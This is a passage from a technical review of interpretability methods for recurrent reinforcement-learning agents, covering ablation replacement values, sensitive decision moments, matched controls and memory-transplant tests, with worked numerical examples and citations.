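The procedure does not define the interaction between inputs. It also requires normally distributed inputs, because otherwise the residuals can still depend on the chosen input. Many hidden units are not normally distributed, because their activation functions hold them between −1 and +1 and a stored bit keeps them near one end of that range. The agent also computes its hidden units itself, so its update would overwrite a substituted history unless the experimenter imposed that history at every step. The method therefore suits observations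 better than hidden units.

### Choosing a replacement value

Every removal test must replace the component's value with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of this replacement. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the current input, and only this effect reflects what the component contributes. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put it in a state unlike any from training.

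To compare the common choices, suppose both copies of the cue are now 2 after a north cue and 4 after a south cue. The agent turns north if $h_1$ is below 3, turns south if it is above 3, and picks either direction with equal probability if it is 3. The table shows what happens after a north cue, when both units start at 2.

| Replacement for $h_1$ | New value | Departure from normal states | Turns north | What it can wrongly show |
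|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Outside the unit's range | Always | No reliance in this episode |
| Mean | 3 | Between the two values the unit takes | 50% | Indecision that the agent never has |
| Added noise (standard deviation 0.5) | Around 2 | Usually small | 98% | Almost no reliance |
| Value from another episode | 2 or 4 | Normal value, but contradicts $h_2$ half of the time | 50% | Damage from the contradiction, in an agent that reads both |
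| Value drawn given $h_2$ | 2 | None | Always | No reliance |

Zero acts here as an exaggerated north cue, so it has no effect after a north cue and reverses the turn after a south cue. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out more generally that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component. Zeroing a unit that always holds 5 deletes no information, but it can still do harm because the rest of the network may depend on that constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the researchers had to keep more of a network's components to maintain its performance when they set the rest to zero.

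The mean usually lies closer to normal activity, though not when a unit takes two well-separated values. Adding a little noise leaves the cue readable, and adding enough to hide it would also push the unit out of its range.

A value from another episode is one that the unit could really have had, so the only possible problem is that it doesn't fit the rest of the state. The agent in the table ignores $h_2$, so the test gives the right answer. An agent that stopped whenever the two units disagreed would stop half of the time during the test, and the experimenter might mistake this for a loss of memory. Drawing the value conditional on the rest of the state prevents such contradictions, but here it only restores the original value.

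Li and Janson propose replacing a component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences that the model must complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did, 33.0% of the damage from the mean, and 17.7% of the damage from a value taken from another prompt. None of these replacements carries information about the current prompt, so the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing.

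### Evidence that the choice changes the result

Researchers who used functional contribution analysis on evolved agents found early on that a neuron's contribution depended strongly on how they disrupted its activity. They then treated a lesion as a noisy channel with adjustable strength, from large to tiny. Weaker lesions gave more accurate predictions, and as the strength fell, the contributions tended towards limiting values, which the researchers took to reflect importance in the intact network. Weak lesions keep the agent close to its normal states but, like other small steps, can fail to detect a stored bit.

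Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a similar dependence in feedforward agents. They compared five methods for producing saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen that matter to an agent's decision. To test a map, they covered the whole screen and then uncovered the pixels in the order the map ranked them. The agent's output should recover sooner with a better map. They ran the test once with a black cover and once with random pixel values.

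For the agent's value estimates in Pac-Man, maps made by hiding patches of the screen behind black squares scored 3.08 with the black cover, compared with 0.53 for random maps. With the random cover they scored 0.54, below the 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey squares scored 2.98 with the random cover, but only about as well as random maps with the black cover. None of the five methods did well on every measure. Huber and colleagues conclude that such maps describe an agent's sensitivity to one kind of perturbation.

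The design of a test can matter more than the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components in GPT-2 small, meaning those that take over when others fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros as the replacement, 0.753 with means, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.699 with Gaussian noise. Ranking them by their effect when others are already missing scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across the four replacements.

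### Expected answers from abnormal states

Values taken from real episodes can still combine into a state the agent never reaches. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping single coordinates between natural states must sometimes produce an unnatural one, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the axes. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. This can happen even when the two units are uncorrelated, as they are if the states fill the disc evenly.

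An abnormal state is harmless if the abnormal part doesn't affect the rest of the network, as with $h_2$, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive in normal operation. Grant and colleagues built a small example with two classes of states. Adding the average difference between the classes to a state of one class switched the decision to the other class, which would normally count as a success. But in one of the two cases, the whole score came from a unit that is inactive in every natural state.

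Measuring how far an altered state lies from normal ones can fail to identify false successes, where an intervention produces the right answer through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this measure by planting hidden pathways in four language models. They knew which of 1.4 million interventions worked through these pathways because the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest normal state did worse than chance at identifying these false successes, which tended to be closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

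Liu and Chen got better results by checking later activity. They forced later units back into their normal ranges and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This measure scored 0.82 to 1.00, on the same scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect), when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. It was unreliable when every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Hawes and Nolan checked that single units fired within their usual range, which would miss such combinations too, but they also checked the overall trajectory.

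How often this happens without planted pathways is uncertain. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In one grammar task with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search out of the part of the state known to hold the answer.

### Directions instead of units

A network can spread one memory over many units, so a direction or subspace is often a better component than a single unit. An experimenter can describe the two copies, $h_1$ and $h_2$, by their sum $h_1 + h_2$ and difference $h_1 - h_2$. In normal operation the sum carries the cue and the difference is always zero. Swapping the sum between a north episode and a south one changes both copies together, so the agent turns the other way without entering a contradictory state. This test shows that the agent relies on the cue in this pair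 of units, but not which of the two it reads. Principal component analysis finds this kind of rotation automatically, but it removes only correlation, not other forms of dependence.

Researchers can also find the subspace with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation of the state until swapping the chosen subspace between two inputs produces the behaviour a hypothesis predicts. Because any route to that behaviour counts as success, the search can find an abnormal one. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with planted pathways that pushed units out of range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task worked mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on abnormal later activity reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%. Grant and colleagues instead trained the search to bring altered states close to the average of natural states with the intended values. In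 a synthetic test, this reduced the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy.

Neither remedy removes the trade-off. To find out whether the network reads $h_1$ or $h_2$, an experimenter has to give them different values, which perfect copies never have in normal operation. If the copies are imperfect, the experimenter can compromise by varying $h_1$ only as much as it normally varies for the given value of $h_2$. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) develops restrictions of this kind for tables of data, where free shuffling can produce impossible records, such as a child who is retired. It reports that the restricted methods identify the important variables much better than free shuffling does.

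At a correlation of 0.9, $h_2$ leaves 19% of the variance of $h_1$ unexplained, which is enough to show that the score follows $h_1$. At 0.99 only 2% remains, and a small error in the estimated relationship between the units could outweigh it. In that case, the experimenter can set the units to values that break their usual relationship and check that several replacement values give the same result, or limit the claim to the pair.

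## Moments when almost any disturbance changes the action

At a high-sensitivity moment, almost any disturbance of the state changes the action. This sensitivity can arise because the policy scores two or more actions almost equally or because the recurrent update enlarges small differences. Every component looks important at such a step, so a perturbation can mislead even if the experimenter chose the replacement value carefully.

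### An undecided policy

Suppose an agent chooses between north and south, and a logistic function turns its score $y$ into the probability $p$ of going north. A small change in the score then moves the probability at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dy} = p(1-p)$$

The slope of the action probability with respect to the score, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, so the same small change in the score moves the probability about 25 times as far when the policy is undecided. For example, lowering the score by 0.4 takes an undecided policy from 0.50 to 0.40, but a decided one only from 0.990 to 0.985.

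The contrast is sharper if the agent always takes the more probable action. Near a tie, a tiny change in the score can reverse the choice, whereas at $p = 0.99$ the score has to fall by 4.6.

### A disturbance that grows

The one-bit memory unit with the update $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ shrinks small disturbances near its two stable values but doubles them near zero. If a faint cue leaves the unit at exactly zero, a disturbance of +0.01 grows to 0.55 in six steps and 0.95 in nine, while a disturbance of −0.01 produces the opposite memory. Disturbing any other component that feeds into the unit could have the same effect.

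To measure such growth, researchers run two copies of a system from almost identical states and record the distance $\delta$ between them. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* uses the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, which averages the logarithm of the growth at each step over $K$ steps. The distances in between cancel out of the sum, which leaves only the first and the last:

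$$\lambda = \frac{\log\delta_{t+K} - \log\delta_t}{K-1}$$

A negative value means the copies converge. Over 1,000 steps, trained recurrent policies had mostly negative values in mazes and the game Jumper, while networks with random weights had positive ones. Trained agents therefore tend to recover from small disturbances in the long run.

But an average over 1,000 steps can hide a short burst of growth. If the distance doubles at each of five steps, becoming 32 times as large, and then shrinks by 10% at each of the other 995, the indicator is still about −0.10. An experimenter looking for sensitive moments needs windows of only a few steps.

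The agent's body and surroundings can also amplify a disturbance. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) made tiny changes to the state of the environment, not to the agent's memory. The resulting differences grew exponentially with all three training algorithms they studied when the agent had to make a simulated body stand, walk or run. In simple tasks such as balancing a pole, the differences died out with two of the algorithms. In one walking task, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after 50 steps. Perturbing the agent's memory can set off the same process once it changes an action. Feeding the same recorded observations to both copies of the agent removes this effect and leaves only the growth inside the network.

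Sensitivity also depends on the direction of the disturbance. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) perturbed the recurrent state of a simulated four-legged robot as it walked. A push along the first principal component shifted the timing of the gait when the state was already moving in that direction. The same push at a later step, when the state was moving at right angles to it, had virtually no effect. One push is therefore not enough to establish how sensitive a step is in general.

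### How the choice of moment can reverse a ranking

Suppose an experimenter tests unit A at junctions, where the policy's action is uncertain ($p = 0.50$), and unit B in corridors, where the action is almost certain ($p = 0.99$). The numbers are invented, and the changes in score assume that every perturbation in a column moves the probability by the same amount.

| Average effect | Unit A | Controls for A | Unit B | Controls for B |
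|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Change in score | 2.20 | 1.99 | 1.84 | 0.70 |

A appears eight times as important as B when measured by the raw change in probability. Subtracting the matched controls reverses the ranking, leaving 0.02 for A and 0.04 for B. The reversal is clearer in the scores, where the excess is 0.20 for A and 1.14 for B. Almost all of A's apparent importance came from testing it at junctions.

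A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Choose the moments in advance and test every component at all of them.
2. At each moment, also apply several matched control perturbations.
3. Subtract the average effect of the controls from the effect of the component, or divide by it.
4. Put the results on a common scale within each step before averaging over steps.
5. Report both scores and probabilities.

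### Testing at the same moments

Testing every component at the same moments is difficult because a perturbation can change where the agent goes next. Hawes and Nolan avoided this problem when they tested individual neurons in their track-running agent. To test every neuron with the same inputs at the same places, they fed the network precomputed inputs for a run at constant speed. They silenced one neuron's output to the rest of the recurrent network but left its connection to the output layer intact, then measured how far the peak probability of stopping had moved along the track.

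*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* uses 252 recorded moments for the same purpose. Setting the motor state to zero had a median effect of 2.4 on the action (excluding the first step of each episode), compared with 1.5 for blanking the inputs about the body and the movement command. The choice of moments cannot explain this difference, but the size of the substitutions might. Changing the depth image had exactly zero effect at all 252 moments.

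### What the controls should match

The simplest way to match a control disturbance to the one being tested is to give it the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a direction in language models' activations that changes how often the models decline to answer. Its controls, random directions of the same length, had no clear systematic effect in a single run.

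When the perturbation removes something, the control should remove a similar amount. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds randomly chosen features to the control set until removing that set would eliminate about as much activity as removing the features under test. This would also improve the comparison between the two groups of 37 channels in the Sokoban agent, which matched the number of channels but not the size of the disturbance.

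The closest way to match a control to the perturbation under test is by its effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests directions that push a language model towards a particular behaviour. The gain averaged 0.124 for these directions and was close to zero for the controls, which were random directions of equal length, directions computed from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. For a maze agent, an experimenter could scale each control until it changed the corridor actions as much as the perturbation under test, then compare their effects at the junction. This test is too strict if the perturbed component also has a real function in the corridor.

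### Subtracting, dividing and normalising

One advantage of dividing by the controls instead of subtracting them is that division cancels any factor that multiplies every effect equally at a sensitive moment, as $p(1-p)$ does for small changes in score. The ratio is 1.05 for unit A and 5 for unit B.

But a ratio is unreliable when the controls have almost no effect. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports that removing 140 selected channels from an image-denoising network reduced its response to an illusion by 43.8%. Removing a random set of 140 channels reduced it by an average of 4.7% across 500 sets, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. The paper gives a ratio of 8.3, which corresponds to a reduction of about 39% rather than 43.8%. With only five random sets, the standard error of the average would have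 been 5.6 points, larger than the 4.7% average, so the ratio could have taken almost any value.

Normalising within each step takes account of how much the controls vary:

$$z_i(t) = \frac{E_i(t) - G(t)}{s(t)}$$

The numerator is the excess effect, and $s(t)$ is the standard deviation of the controls' effects at that step. If $s$ is 0.10 at the junctions and 0.01 in the corridors, A scores 0.2 and B scores 4. Averaging $z_i(t)$ over the steps then keeps a few sensitive steps from dominating the result just because every effect is larger there.

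*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a similar procedure for language models. It subtracts the effect of a random vector of equal length on the same pair of prompts, then standardises the differences within groups. In one answer format, the average standardised effect was 4.94 and ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 over five random vectors. That average covers many prompts, so this doesn't show five controls are enough at a single step.

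An alternative is to count how many controls have a smaller effect than the component. A component that is no different from 20 controls will still have a larger effect than all of them about once in 21 tests, or 4.8% of the time, so a stricter threshold at any one step requires more controls.

Scores and probabilities need separate reports because a large change in the score of a decided agent can leave its behaviour almost the same.

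### Sensitive directions shared by many states

Random controls can also make a policy look robust when it is highly sensitive to a few directions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) looked for such directions in the screens of agents playing six Atari games. Korkmaz took one screen from one episode, computed a small change that would alter the agent's choice, and added the same change to every screen of another episode. Impact was 0 if the agent scored as well as usual and 1 if it did as badly as an agent that always chose the worst action.

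| Disturbance added to every screen | Range of impact over six games |
|---|---|
| Random noise of the same size | 0.03–0.08 |
| Direction computed from one screen of the same game | 0.52–1.00 |
| Direction computed from one screen of a different game | 0.31–0.99 |

These figures are for one of the two search methods, and the other was less consistent. Korkmaz perturbed observations, not memory, so it remains open whether recurrent states have similar shared directions. If they do, random controls would be too weak a baseline for any component that overlaps with a shared direction, and normalising within each step would not fix this.

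An experimenter could look for a shared direction by computing a sensitive direction at unrelated steps and applying it at the step under test. If that direction also has a strong effect at the tested step, the experimenter can remove its component from the tested perturbation and check whether the remainder still has the effect.

In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and in JamesBond 35% did. A disturbance that favours the same action whatever the agent remembers is more likely to work through a general weakness than by changing a stored cue. In JamesBond, a single shared direction had an impact of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for a new direction computed at every screen. The shared direction kept pushing the agent towards an action that stopped it jumping far enough over obstacles, while the new directions pushed it towards different actions.

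### Combining Sobol' indices over time

Sobol' indices have a related problem when the output changes over time. An index computed at each step is a share of that step's variance, which may differ greatly between steps. Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, illustrate this with an oscillator whose damping, frequency and starting position are uncertain. As the motion dies away, the index for the damping keeps rising, largely because so little variance is left.

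They use a generalised Sobol' index, which adds up the variances over time before dividing:

$$\mathfrak{S}_i = \frac{\int_0^T V_i(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T V(t)\,dt}$$

$V_i(t)$ is the variance that component $i$ explains by itself at time $t$, and $V(t)$ is the total variance of the output. The generalised total index instead uses all the variance that involves component $i$ in the numerator. For an agent that acts in equal steps, sums replace the integrals.

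The formula follows from a definition in terms of covariance, which describes how outputs at different times vary together. The generalised index is the trace of the covariance that component $i$ explains, divided by the trace of the full covariance. In the discrete case, the trace of a covariance matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the variances at the individual steps. The numerator and denominator are therefore the two sums of variances, and the covariances between different steps don't affect the index.

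Since $V_i(t)$ equals the ordinary index $S_i(t)$ multiplied by $V(t)$, the generalised index is a weighted average of the ordinary ones:

$$\mathfrak{S}_i = \frac{\sum_t V(t)\,S_i(t)}{\sum_t V(t)}$$

Suppose a component has an index of 0.9 on each of nine steps with variance 1, and an index of 0.1 on a tenth step with variance 100. The plain mean of the ten indices is 0.82, but the generalised index, which weights each step by its variance, is $(9 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.1)/109$, or 0.17. The tenth step dominates the generalised index, even though the component explains most of the variance on the other nine.

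This weighting makes sense for the oscillator, whose large movements matter more than the last traces of motion. For an agent, it gives high-sensitivity moments the most weight. If the score varies by the same small amount at every step, the variance of the action probability is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^2$, so a step at $p = 0.5$ counts as much as about 640 steps at $p = 0.99$. Using scores as the output removes this factor, but not the effect of disturbances that grow. Temporal Range has a similar bias because it averages the sizes of slopes across steps.

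Alexanderian and colleagues also prove that the generalised total index equals the expected relative error, over the whole period, from freezing a component at a random value. So a small index can justify freezing the component if only the pooled error matters. In the example, if we treat the indices as total indices, freezing the component would still lose 90% of the variance on each of the nine quieter steps. The plain mean avoids this problem, but it gives equal weight to steps where hardly anything changes and sampling error may dominate. Reporting the index and the variance at each step reveals both problems.

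### Critical steps

Researchers call a step critical if the choice of action there has a large effect on the outcome. A step can be sensitive to disturbance without being critical. For example, an agent may be undecided between two equally good routes, even though its choice makes little difference to the outcome. Conversely, an agent at the edge of a cliff may be certain of its action, even though a different one could make it fall.

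Several methods look for critical steps. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) identifies them by how much the expected return varies across the possible actions. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward from its states and actions, then ranks the steps by the model's weights, without needing access to the agent's network. *Apprentice* (2026) counts how many consecutive mistakes an agent can make from a given step before an expert player can no longer recover.

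Two recent studies measured how unevenly critical steps are distributed. In *CARL*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model agent that searches the web to answer questions. At each of 294 states, they drew new actions from the agent's own policy and measured the standard deviation of the final reward. The choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome at more than half of the states, while the standard deviation was above 0.4 at about 10% of them. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measured how much reward an agent lost when they replaced some of its actions with random ones. They also estimated a safety margin for each step, which is the number of random actions the agent could tolerate. In the game Beamrider, 47% of one agent's losses occurred at the 5% of steps with the lowest safety margins.

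The two studies use opposite signs of criticality. Shen and colleagues found that critical states tended to have higher action entropy, meaning that the policy spread probability more evenly across actions, and they use entropy in place of the full measurement because it takes less computation. Grushin and colleagues use the gap between the policy's highest and lowest log probabilities, which is large when the policy gives some action a very low probability.

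A simple case explains much of the disagreement. Suppose there are two actions whose rewards differ by 1, and the policy chooses the better one with probability $p$. When the action is drawn from the agent's own policy, the reward has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Replacing that action with a random one lowers the reward by $p - 0.5$ on average.

| Probability of the better action | Standard deviation under the agent's own policy | Average loss from one random action |
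|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

Both rows involve the same choice, but the two measures rank them in opposite orders. Part of the link between entropy and criticality in Shen and colleagues' study must therefore come from how they measured criticality. The link is only weak evidence that undecided moments matter most.

### Why sensitive moments should stay in the analysis

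Even so, some sensitive moments may be when the agent uses its memory. In the T-maze, the cue affects the turn only at the junction, so excluding junctions as too sensitive would remove the evidence that the agent uses the cue. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) describes a similar dependence on the past in a grid world with a locked door. Its method for finding critical states gives high scores to the states just before and after the agent tries to open the door, but much lower scores if the agent has not picked up the key.

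Storing a memory can also require high sensitivity. The one-bit unit amplifies small differences near zero, so a faint cue can become a lasting memory. Leaving out the steps where disturbances grow could therefore remove the moment when the agent stores the cue.

The experimenter should keep the steps where almost any disturbance changes the action, and compare components within them. The experimenter can group steps by general sensitivity, $G(t)$, and report each component's excess effect in each group. If the agent relies on the cue at the junction, reversing the cue should have a larger effect there than the matched controls do.

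Probabilities can understate this difference. A probability that starts at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, so if the controls move it by 0.38, the excess can be at most 0.12. The score has no such limit. If reversing the cue changes the score by 6 and the controls change it by 1.99, the excess is 4.01, about 20 times that of unit A.

General sensitivity at a junction is also worth reporting in its own right. An agent that has stored the cue securely usually arrives with a firm preference for one direction. If almost any disturbance can change its turn, the cue may be weak or missing in that episode. The experimenter can test this by checking whether the agent turns the wrong way more often in such episodes.

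## Tests of what a particular memory is used for

A component can have a larger effect than its matched controls and still not store what its label suggests. To show that an agent uses a component as its memory of a cue, a test must establish three things. Behaviour that depends on the cue must change, for example by the maze agent turning the other way at the junction. Behaviour that doesn't depend on the cue, such as walking down the corridor, must stay the same. Finally, the change must match the content the experimenter inserts, because general damage would not be expected to favour the direction the experimenter chose.

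### Effects on one action and effects on all of them

An early method for separating these effects came from work on saliency maps. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Removing White's queen makes every move worse for White, so methods that measure the overall change in the program's evaluations mark the queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. The same methods also mark a certain black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive, even though this doesn't affect the move that Stockfish chose.

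Their alternative is SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It uses $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent expects from action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $s'$ the perturbed state. Specificity is the drop in the chosen action's share of the total, after a softmax turns the values into shares:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

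If every value falls by the same amount, as roughly happens when the white queen disappears, $\Delta p$ is zero. Relevance depends on the balance among the other actions:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. $K$ is therefore 1 if the perturbation leaves the balance among the other actions unchanged, and it approaches 0 as that balance shifts. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

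$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose a maze agent at the junction assigns a value of 3 to turning north and 1 each to turning south and waiting, so it turns north.

| Effect of the perturbation | New values (north, south, wait) | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values fall by 2 | 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| South rises by 2 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| North and south trade values | 1, 3, 1 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
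| North falls by 4 | −1, 1, 1 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.84 |

SARFA correctly gives the uniform fall a score of zero. But swapping the values of north and south, which is what a reversed cue should do, scores lower than lowering the value of north alone, because $K$ counts the rise in south's value as a side effect. SARFA is designed to find what supports the chosen action, so it is a poor measure of whether a memory redirects the agent to a particular alternative.

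Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who each received fifteen puzzles, some with a map and some without.

| Map shown with the puzzle | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72% | 67 s |
| None | 57% | 78 s |
| Method of Greydanus and colleagues (2018) | 41% | 71 s |
| Method of Iyer and colleagues (2018) | 25% | 102 s |

The paper's text describes the last method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts its figures. The study measures how useful the maps are to people, not how accurately they show what the program relied on. A map of the pieces that a chess teacher would point out could help players even if Stockfish had chosen the move for other reasons. In a second test, SARFA's maps matched the pieces that three strong players had marked as important better than the earlier methods' maps did, but this test also compares the maps with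 human judgement.

Huber and colleagues tested the faithfulness of five methods, including SARFA, which did comparatively well when its settings suited the way they covered the screen. All these experiments changed board squares or pixels rather than memory. SARFA's formulas need only the action values, so an experimenter could apply them to a perturbed hidden state, but would have to check separately which action replaced the original one.

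### Removing what a memory holds

Several studies from 2026 intervene on memory. In one experiment in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, an agent navigates a maze but sees only the 3-by-3 patch around it. It plays several episodes in the same maze and keeps its hidden state between them, so it can learn the route. The researchers used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two sets of data that vary together, to rank directions in the hidden state by how closely they tracked the agent's routes. They then started the agent with the hidden state it has after settling on a good route, but with parts of that state randomised.

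| Starting state | Most common time to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| No memory of the maze | About 250 steps |
| Complete state from a settled agent | About 50 steps |
| The same, with all but the top-ranked directions randomised | About 50 steps |
| The same, with only the top-ranked directions randomised | About 250 steps |

The last two rows act as controls for each other. Randomising the lower-ranked directions did not slow the agent, as it should have if disturbing any part of the state disrupted it. When the top-ranked directions were randomised, the agent took about as long as one with no memory of the maze, whereas a generally disrupted agent might well have taken longer. The result is good evidence that the top-ranked directions carry what the agent needs to find its way, at least in a gated recurrent unit trained on mazes. However, the experiment measured only speed. Inserting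 the state from a different maze would have shown whether the agent tries to follow the route stored in that state.

Clearing the whole memory is a less specific test. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, built an agent that keeps up to 32 recent steps in a buffer and everything older in a summary of fixed size. When the buffer is full, the agent combines it with the old summary to write a new one, then empties the buffer. In one task, Key-to-Door, the agent repeatedly has to reach a hidden key and then a hidden door in a dark 8-by-8 room. It completed 29.1 doors in 500 steps, compared with 2.0 for an agent trained without a lasting summary. When the researchers cleared the summary at every rewrite, its benefit disappeared on all four tasks.

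On a card-counting task, the agent whose summary was cleared did much worse than the one trained without a summary. Both had the same recent steps to work from, so missing information can't explain the gap. The first agent had learned to depend on its summary and didn't fall back on its buffer of recent steps when the summary was empty. Its drop in performance therefore overstates the value of the information in the summary.

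In a T-maze with a 128-cell corridor, clearing the summary reduced the agent's success rate to about half, the same as that of an agent that always turns the same way. The agent must still have been walking to the junction and turning to succeed that often, so clearing the summary removed the effect of the cue but left the rest of the behaviour largely intact.

The pattern of losses across tasks can also help show what a memory is used for. The test suites in *MemJev* need different parts of the robot policy's memory. The Counting tasks require the robot to track its own repeated actions, while most tasks in the other suites begin with a video demonstration. The researchers stopped the policy from storing either the frames of the demonstration or those of its own actions. They also replaced its memory before every decision with memory from the corresponding point in another episode of the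 same task.

| Memory | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 57.3% | 67.0% | 49.5% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| Demonstration not stored | 33.9% | 68.5% | 21.5% | 35.0% | 10.5% |
| Own actions not stored | 39.5% | 13.0% | 42.0% | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| From another episode | 36.6% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 28.0% | 31.5% |

Leaving out the demonstration ruined Imitation and didn't affect Counting, while leaving out the robot's own actions ruined Counting and hardly affected Imitation. General fragility would not produce these opposite patterns. The results show that the policy uses each part of its history where the task requires it, but they don't show that a particular stored item leads to a particular choice.

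### Why a fall in success is not enough

The last row of the table comes from a state transplant. Success fell to 36.6%, from 56.9% in the comparable intact run (the average over three intact runs was 57.3%). Out of 800 episodes, the robot solved 187 only with its own memory and 25 only with the other episode's. The transplant clearly did harm, but this result is harder to interpret because the robot may have acted on the other episode's history, or the mismatched memory may have disrupted its behavior.

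Suppose a robot has to lift whichever of three cups hides a cube. The experimenter replaces the robot's own memory, which points to the left cup, with the donor's memory, which points to the right one.

| Cup the robot lifts | Confused robot | Robot that usually follows its memory |
|---|---|---|
| Left (correct) | 33% | 33% |
| Middle | 33% | 0% |
| Right (donor's) | 33% | 67% |

Success is the same in both columns. Only the share of choices that match the donor's memory separates them, and *MemJev* doesn't report it.

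*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) has the same limitation. It covers agents that save notes in files during long tasks. Blanking the notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 percentage points on average, and replacing them with notes of equal length from another task lowered it by 11.5. The agents evidently need the right notes, but we can't tell from these figures whether the wrong notes misled the agents or were just useless.

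A transplant can also put the agent in a situation it never encountered in training. In *MemBodied* (2026), a robot policy that kept its memory from one episode to the next succeeded in 36.8% of episodes, compared with 50.0% when the memory was reset. The old contents may have interfered with the new task, as the paper suggests. But the policy had always started training episodes with a reset memory, so any leftover state might have lowered the success rate, regardless of what it stored.

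The best control for these problems is a donor whose memory holds the same fact. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used this control in a colour-memory task, with 388 pairs of episodes.

| Change to the robot's memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| Smallest change that the number format allows | 11.9% |
| Memory from an episode with the same colour | 13.1% |
| Memory from an episode with a different colour | 14.2% |

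The experiment shows that the outcomes are sensitive to interventions on memory, but given the first two rows, the 14.2% doesn't establish that they depend on the stored colour. Installing a different colour changed only about four more outcomes than installing the same colour, and a practically invisible change had almost as large an effect. That change also went through the routine that installs the memory, so the routine itself may have contributed.

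### Behaviour that follows the donor

Wang and colleagues measured their agent's behavior after a transplant as well as its performance. At one rewrite, they replaced the agent's summary with one from a different room and left its buffer and weights unchanged. As a control, they cleared the summary once at the same point. On its next attempt in Key-to-Door, the agent with the transplanted summary went first to where the key had been in the other room far more often than it did with its own summary or a cleared one. The cleared agent is the right comparison because it sometimes reaches that location by chance while searching.

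The agent with the donor's summary also completed fewer doors over the rest of the task than the cleared agent did, as we would expect if it acted on the wrong information. This drop would be ambiguous by itself, but together with the visits to the donor's key it is strong evidence of specific reliance.

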